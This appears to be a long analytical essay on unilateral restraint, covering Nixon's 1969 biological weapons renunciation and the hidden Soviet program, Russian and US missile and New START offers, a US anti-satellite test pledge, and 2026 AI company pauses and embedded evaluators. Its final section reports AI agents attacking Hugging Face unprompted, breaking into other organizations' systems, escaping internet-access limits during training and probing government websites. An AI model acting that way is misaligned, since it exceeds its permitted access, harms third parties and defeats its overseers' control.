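The announcement did not settle whether the United States would give up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, while the State Department wanted to give them up. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms but allow the same substances if chemists made them. Meselson pointed out that the two would be hard to tell apart on a battlefield.

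In 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons. Meselson had written him a mostly technical memo on the issue, which also quoted a question from a Washington Post editorial about how the president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that this passage, which concerned the president's credibility, was the only part that mattered to Nixon. The story is a secondhand memory from decades ago, but it is consistent with a decision that gave up little of military value.

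### What the United States destroyed and kept

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions by 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched. The United States also began turning former weapons laboratories over to the National Cancer Institute. Restarting a large program after that would have taken time, though Meselson thinks a country that decided to make simple biological weapons could do so without much difficulty.

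Nixon kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. He also kept defensive biological research, and his order allowed work on "offensive aspects" of germs where researchers needed it to decide on defenses. The exception was reasonable because it is hard to prepare for a weapon without studying it. But outsiders checking the pledge would have to judge both whether American scientists were growing a germ and why.

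Nixon also endorsed a draft treaty that Britain had presented in Geneva that August. State Department historians write that the renunciation was meant to prepare the way for the treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons, but it does not ban research or provide for inspections. According to Leitenberg, the British draft included a research ban and on-site checks, and the superpowers removed them.

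### Why Moscow expanded its program

The Soviet program began in 1928, decades before the American renunciation, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. By the late 1960s it was stagnating. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on Soviet biology, had held genetics back for a generation, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, claimed that the military command considered ending it. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's announcement may have strengthened the doubters.

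They lost to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union was far behind. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said that party leaders would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Smirnov wanted to save his program. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention.

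The program's supporters also said that the United States was lying. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB told them that American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew this was false but may not have told others. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a small delegation to the former American weapons facilities and complained that the visit was superficial. A more thorough visit would still have come too late to affect the decision.

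The FBI and the Army had made Nixon's pledge harder to believe. As part of an effort to feed false information to Soviet intelligence, they sent messages through a double agent after November 1969 claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive program. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Schelling had warned that a government offering restraint without a treaty must make its intentions clear, but these messages contradicted the president.

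It is uncertain how much damage this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that the messages may have led to the huge Soviet anthrax program. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that they had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee documents that never mention the messages, but the documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. Both claims could be true, because Moscow may have decided to cheat for its own reasons and then made more anthrax to keep up with an American program that did not exist.

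### A weapons program under civilian cover

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organization that hid weapons work behind legitimate research. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of activity at any site. The Defense Ministry probably employed another 15,000 people at its own facilities. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history, gives the same total of 65,000. Leitenberg counts only 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, but Davis's 52 include workshops, garages and sites that existed only as cover.

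By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Davis writes that missiles carrying plague could have reached the United States before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads and says the Soviet systems could not have reached any American state except Alaska. If he is right, the countries most at risk were China and the European members of NATO.

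In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and drifted on the wind over part of the city and six villages beyond it. The Soviet government closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. The outbreak should have alarmed Western governments, but a senior British official still described the biological threat that year as nebulous. Davis blames the renunciation and the convention for this complacency. Nixon had promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs, but Western governments then cut budgets, closed intelligence desks and let their specialists retire or move to other work.

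Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, convinced them after he defected to Britain in 1989. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991 they pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. In October 1991, while his government was still concealing it, he answered Bush's cuts in tactical nuclear weapons with cuts of his own. Leitenberg notes that the military had habitually lied to Gorbachev and that he was then at his weakest politically, which may explain why he did not confront the officers who ran the program.

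In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the convention and that the program had continued until that March. The same year another defector, Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, helped persuade the Americans and British that it was still running. In September Russia promised them access to its military laboratories, but talks on how to carry out the promise failed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. After Vladimir Putin took power, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

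### Did the pledge fail?

If the renunciation was meant to get the Soviet Union to stop its own biological weapons program, it failed. Moscow took the American example as a trick or an opportunity, and NATO countries were poorly prepared for the weapons the Soviets developed. The pledge may also have made them less prepared, if Davis is right about its effect on Western intelligence.

It doesn't follow that keeping the American weapons would have worked better. Smirnov and his allies used an imaginary American program to win support for their own, and a real one would have given them a stronger argument. The United States could also have given up the weapons and kept its specialists and intelligence desks. Davis's complaint is therefore mainly about what Western governments did after 1969.

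The pledge seems to have been sound because it did not depend on a Soviet response. The United States stood to lose almost nothing if the Soviet Union did not match its restraint. It could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, its own services had shown little interest in germ weapons, and it was no longer showing other countries an inexpensive way to kill on a large scale.

It is harder to show that the pledge created a norm. By its own account, Iraq started a biological weapons program by 1974, and by the end of 1990 it had filled missile warheads and probably bombs. Meselson reports a former Soviet negotiator's argument that even an unverified treaty helps, because when officials discuss a secret program, a diplomat can ask what will happen if other countries find out. That did not stop the Soviet program in 1971. But the ban did make Moscow hide its weapons, so it could not use them to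 deter other countries.

The convention was legally binding, but Moscow violated it from the day it took effect. Signing even helped the Soviet Union deceive others, because it appeared to be complying. Although the convention had no inspections, it allowed the United States and Britain to accuse Moscow of breaking its own commitment once Pasechnik had disclosed the violations. Nixon's announcement alone would not have given them grounds to do so.

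### Why the research was easy to hide

Germ weapons have a limited shelf life, so a country's lasting advantage is the ability to make them quickly. That ability depends on seed cultures, fermenters and trained people, all of which also have peaceful uses. In November 1986 Soviet leaders began considering a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. Under that plan there would have been no bombs to count, but the emergency plants could still have produced thousands of tons of agent.

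Soviet biotechnology had real civilian uses, which made them good cover for weapons work. Soviet industry already used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. A top-secret order of 1971 promoted modern biotechnology for the military, and another in 1974 promoted it for medicine, agriculture and industry. Soviet institutes worked on vaccines and weapons side by side. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but outsiders needed access to the scientists or their plans to learn what the work was for.

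An innocent government can show what it has destroyed but cannot show that it has hidden nothing. Zilinskas describes a Soviet claim, which Russia still makes, that the United States closed its weapons laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. No tour of Fort Detrick could disprove that. Soviet intelligence never located such a program in the United States, but this did not end the claim.

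Access over a long period worked better than a single visit. American and European programs to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work let foreigners see what was happening there, and Leitenberg says this access gave assurance that the work had become legitimate. Foreigners had no such access to the Defense Ministry's laboratories.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed after the United States withdrew. Meselson blames the American drug manufacturers' association, which assumed that visits would harm its members. Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, told him the company would have welcomed inspectors in its factories, where there were few secrets, but would not have let them examine its research and development laboratories. Inspections limited to factories could have found a plant making anthrax but would have missed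 the kind of laboratory where Soviet scientists engineered new strains.

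## Recent arms offers that the other side did not match

Between 2019 and 2025, Russia twice offered restraint to the United States and its allies, first on intermediate-range missiles and then on long-range nuclear warheads. In 2022, the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests and asked other countries to do the same. Launchers and satellite debris are far easier to observe than work in a germ laboratory, but the most important rivals did not publicly commit to matching any of these offers.

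### Russia's halt on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States left the treaty in 2019 over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Putin then declared that Russia would not deploy missiles of these ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. He asked NATO to declare its own moratorium.

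NATO replied that the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, so a mutual halt would leave Russia with these missiles and NATO with none. Moscow insisted that the missile flew less than 500 kilometers and had never broken the treaty, in which case Russia was offering to give up only missiles it had not yet fielded. The United States also wanted intermediate-range missiles in Asia, because China had never joined the treaty. But Putin's offer applied region by region, so Washington could have matched the halt in Europe alone, which made the 9M729 the more serious obstacle.

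Russia's next version was worse for NATO. In December 2021, two months before invading Ukraine, Russia proposed that neither it nor the United States deploy such missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere within its territory from which they could hit the other country. A missile with a range of 2,500 kilometers based near Moscow can reach Berlin but not the United States. Russia could therefore have kept such missiles within range of Europe, while the United States would have had to keep its own out of Europe.

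Russia's restraint was also harder to check than NATO's. Parliaments and journalists would notice American missiles arriving in Germany, but a satellite photograph of a Russian launcher does not show how far its missile can fly, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual checks on missile sites in Kaliningrad and on American missile-defense bases in Europe, but NATO did not take this up. Kristensen and colleagues write that debris found in Ukraine confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had fired the 9M729 there, in line with earlier reports of its use in 2022 and 2025. If the 2022 report is right, Russia was firing the disputed missile in Europe while its moratorium was nominally in force.

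On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry ended its moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles. It cited American plans to put Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026 (Millennium Post, *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium*, 2025) and accused NATO of refusing to declare a reciprocal moratorium (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles*, 2025). The missiles for Germany had not arrived, so under Putin's 2019 wording they did not yet release Russia from its promise in Europe. The ministry wrote only that the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles (quoted in The Kyiv Independent, *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short-, intermediate-range missiles*). Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had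 to use such methods "to cool down overheated heads in some NATO capitals" (Komersant Ukrainian, *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*).

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data. Russia still promised to keep to the limits, and the United States said it would do the same. This match succeeded, but it was easy because the treaty had three years left to run and both governments had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers around its limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

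On September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty's expiry on February 5, 2026. According to RFE/RL, he added the condition that the United States not take steps that "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials". He did not define such steps. The Russian Foreign Ministry's later complaints about American missile defenses suggest that work on those defenses might have counted, and Moscow could have cited almost any progress on them as grounds to quit.

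Trump first called the offer a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, writes that negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding as the treaty ran out. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On the day New START expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a new treaty.

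Accounts differ on whether the United States refused the offer. Reuters, in Internazionale's *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026), reported that Trump had declined it, and Kristensen and colleagues cite a statement by Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejecting it. Moscow said it had received no formal answer. Both accounts can be true, because a government can reject an offer in public without replying through diplomatic channels.

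Russia's position shifted within a week. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued as the treaty expired, declared both countries free to choose their next steps. On February 11, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. The Moscow Times (2026) called this backtracking. Lavrov also thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed the limits. A State Department official said he knew of no informal understanding, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

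This is close to Schelling's tacit bargaining. But the United States has not said that it is restraining itself, so Moscow can't tell whether the Americans are holding back or preparing slowly.

American officials objected mostly to what the offer left out. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". The 1991 pledges had narrowed that lead but not removed it. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control was impossible without China, whose arsenal is growing fast. China refuses to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Its disarmament ambassador still urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer, which required no concession from China.

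Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, made the case for accepting. She warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if both countries started to build up. She wanted to keep the limits for a year to stop the Russians "sprinting away from us", as Breaking Defense (2026) quotes her. The estimates by the Federation of American Scientists and by Kristensen and colleagues show how much each side could add to its deployed forces:

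| Method | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load weapons onto bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Add warheads to submarine missiles | 400–500 | 200–300 | Months |
| Add warheads to land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

Russia is not clearly ahead by these numbers, though American crews and factories are already behind on replacing old weapons. Waiting a year would have put neither side at much of a disadvantage, since the slowest way to build up takes several years anyway and the fastest would still have been available. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it could carry, so either country could have loaded hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles onto its bombers without exceeding the limits that Putin offered to keep.

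### Keeping the limits without inspections

By late November 2026 there was no public proof that either country had exceeded the limits, and no reliable way for outsiders to rule it out. Russia's last official figure, from September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the cap of 1,550. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. Kristensen and colleagues judged in 2026 that Russia appeared to remain below the limits. Their estimates for its land-based and submarine missiles add up to 1,596 warheads, which would be over the cap, but such estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish 1,550 from 1,600.

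The US Congress provided $62 million to reopen missile submarine launch tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with New START. The work could begin in March 2026 but would probably take months or years. In November 2026 Russia and its military allies said they regretted that Putin's initiative "was not implemented", according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Their complaint was that there was no agreement, not that Washington had broken the limits.

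Without inspectors, satellites can still check a limit on launchers fairly well, but not a limit on warheads, because a missile carrying one warhead looks the same from above as a missile carrying six. Under New START, inspectors visited missile, bomber and submarine bases to check warhead numbers. The two sides also notified each other when they moved weapons, more than 25,000 times over the life of the treaty, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Without those notifications, an analyst who sees a missile leave its silo has to guess whether it is going for repair.

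Most of this verification had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and data exchanges and notifications stopped in 2023. The American finding about 2024 therefore came from national technical means, which could detect a large build-up but not whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit. A few extra warheads hardly matter militarily when each side has more than a thousand, but an unresolved suspicion gives opponents of restraint an argument. Trump's charge of gross violation probably had more to do with the suspended inspections than with any warhead count, since his own State Department had found no large excess.

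The Federation of American Scientists proposes "cooperative technical means" as a partial substitute. Governments would use satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track their bombers without sending inspectors. This would help with launchers but would not show what is under a missile's nose cone.

### The American pledge on satellites

On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the earth's surface to a satellite without first entering orbit. Russia had destroyed one of its own dead satellites five months earlier, and the United States had criticized the test for endangering the International Space Station with debris. Harris called on all nations to join the pledge, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms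 in Space* (2022) presents the pledge as the start of an international norm.

The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The Navy had already hit a failed American reconnaissance satellite in 2008 with a missile fired from a cruiser. The pledge let the United States keep its missiles and did not cover their use in war, tests that destroyed nothing, or weapons in orbit. The Aerospace Corporation's *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm* (2022) calls it "novel if narrow". The United States may even have gained from the pledge if nobody matched it, since its armed forces depend heavily on satellites that debris could damage.

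By the end of 2023 more than thirty other states, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, had joined the US pledge to end anti-satellite missile tests, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite. *U.S. commits to ending anti-satellite missile testing, calls for global agreement* (Sheetz, 2022) lists four countries that had done so: the United States, Russia, China and India. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining.

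Moscow and Beijing objected that the 2022 pledge left the United States free to develop, keep and use anti-satellite weapons. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which Washington rejected partly because it did not cover missiles launched from the ground. Each side wanted to restrict the weapons it feared from the other. In September 2026 the American Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had enough orbital weapons to protect its troops, according to *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The pledge does not cover such weapons, so the objection that it was narrow has some merit.

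The offer to stop destructive anti-satellite tests was the easiest of the three to check, because several countries can track the debris and a government could not hide a test for long. But nobody can verify from outside that a country has lost the ability to destroy satellites, because missile-defense interceptors can also do it.

### Invitations and public arguments

Russia would probably have welcomed acceptance of both its offers, and the United States would have liked Russia and China to stop making debris. Wanting acceptance therefore does not distinguish an invitation from a public argument. Whether the other side would have been better off accepting matters more.

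As NATO saw the facts, the missile moratorium would not have left it better off, because Russia would have kept the 9M729. A serious offer would have included that missile from the start. Russia and China had less to lose from matching the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, since both had already shown that they could hit a satellite, but matching it would not have limited the American weapons that worried them. The pledge was mainly useful for persuading third countries that such tests are irresponsible, a respectable aim that did not require Russia or China to match it.

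The New START offer is harder to classify. It was close to an invitation, because it named a limit the United States was already keeping and asked for only a year. It was also an argument aimed at a wider audience. A month after Putin's speech, the diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov presented the offer to a UN committee as a step to prevent an arms race (Vorontsov (2025)), and Russian officials have brought up the lack of an American response ever since. Gorbachev's unmatched test halt had similar uses. Publicity alone does not prove bad faith. Osgood recommended it, and Russia also pursued this offer privately in Abu Dhabi.

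Vague conditions in an offer are a better warning sign. Putin's clause about the balance of deterrence let Moscow decide when the United States had broken the bargain. Bush attached no conditions to his main cuts in 1991. Washington could easily have tested Putin's intentions by accepting the numerical limits and rejecting the clause.

In October 2026 Putin said he was ready for talks on long-range weapons, but Moscow had still received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti. The declaration that he, Trump and Xi issued in Shenzhen in November contained no plan for such talks, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The year for which he offered to keep the limits ends in February 2027, when Russia is due to consider whether to continue.

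## AI companies' pauses and matching pledges in 2026

Companies that build frontier AI can also announce restraint and hope that their competitors follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so most visibly in 2026. In September, OpenAI promised to match an Anthropic pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both companies also paused some of their work that summer, but each did so because of its own accidents.

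### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, promising not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

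Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In February, a highly capable model meant roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the second situation, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot. It will then delay until it catches up with them on safety.

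Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Schelling's tacit restraint was conditional too, but each side held back until the other moved, whereas Anthropic goes ahead by default until it has evidence that it can safely stop.

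The number of competitors helps explain the change. Bush needed only one government to follow him in 1991. Suppose a pause pays off for Anthropic only if all four of its main American competitors match it, and each would do so with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all four match is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Anthropic could accept a loss of at most about 0.7 times the gain under the first mover's condition, *c* < *pb*/(1 − *p*), compared with up to four times the gain if it had a single competitor with the same 0.8 probability of matching. The companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A match by OpenAI might lead others to match, but one refusal could also give the rest a reason to refuse.

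The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. In April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps February's conditions and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where those conditions do not apply. A competitor can't rely on that, because Anthropic would decide each case for itself.

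### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 had signed by September. Their main concern was automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They feared that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control the results.

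The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they did not say what the tools would be. They wanted governments to build something like the seismic network in the nuclear cases before anyone declared a moratorium.

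OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Doing so required little of them, so it is weak evidence that either would slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary, and that no single company could risk starting one. The letter did let each company see how many people at the others shared the worry.

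### Amodei's three steps

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

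Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean companies taking the time to make their models safe and outsiders confirming it, not a halt to training.

The first of his three steps was for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to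 seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

Amodei offered to accept evaluators before any agreed slowdown, reversing the order of 1991, when Bush and Gorbachev cut weapons without inspectors. He called the evaluators the key to verifying later pacing commitments. Accepting them was also a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than slowing down, since it had already worked on several reviews over the past year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

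### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day on the need to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. A second Outlook India article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026), notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan and that the timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing a possible share offering.

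Musk's version would miss much of what worried Amodei, because agents can cause harm inside a company or on the internet long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related point about testing. Outside evaluators usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

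Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly disagreed on September 15. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His position is coherent, since a company can hold back its own faulty model without anyone's help. But it does not address the pressure to skip the delay when competitors are about to release something better, which was the reason Anthropic had given for no longer promising to pause alone.

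### Pauses that no competitor prompted

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies paused some training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that the pause lasted two weeks and that it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and, for several weeks, training in its riskier environments.

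OpenAI paused again in September. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then said it would stop other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

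The two leading companies held back work during the same weeks in August, but each decided when to restart by looking at its own safeguards, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. The pauses could have looked like a matched halt from outside, but they are not evidence that one company will stop because another has. They do suggest that a company can pause for a few weeks without losing its place at the frontier. In mid-September the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, still thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and doubted that others would catch up.

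Nobody outside the companies could check any of these pauses when they happened. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack, not whether OpenAI's training had stopped. Neither company had yet given outside evaluators employee-like access, so the public had only the companies' own statements.

Government pressure caused other delays that year. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A competitor might not have been able to distinguish these delays from unilateral restraint.

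No competitor is publicly known to have paused because OpenAI did. It is unclear when OpenAI ended its September pause. In mid-November it announced that METR would examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, which suggests that it was training large models again or expected to do so soon.

### Evaluators move in

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic set up three levels of access, with METR at the highest. The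 biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors, according to its own account, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

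| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, flagged behavior and records of interventions |
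| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI tied the pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote of both companies that the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality", since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

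His criticism is fair in OpenAI's case, because a four-month project with a fixed scope isn't ongoing employee-like access. Anthropic came closer, though it chose its own evaluators and gave them no access to model architecture. But the two chief executives never wrote a joint definition of "employee-like", so OpenAI can present a narrower arrangement as a first phase. The Soviet promise to destroy "a portion" of its naval warheads was similarly open to interpretation.

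Anthropic's example also probably doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. By November OpenAI had signed the accord, and California had sued the company, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control". In ITPro's view, political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz writes that no one was forcing it. OpenAI did face pressure, but Altman made his promise on September 12, before the accord and the lawsuit, so Anthropic's example probably explains the promise better than its final form.

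Amodei believes that companies copy each other's safety practices partly to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. Still, it describes a reward for going first that a nuclear power does not have, because the first company may gain recruits even if nobody follows.

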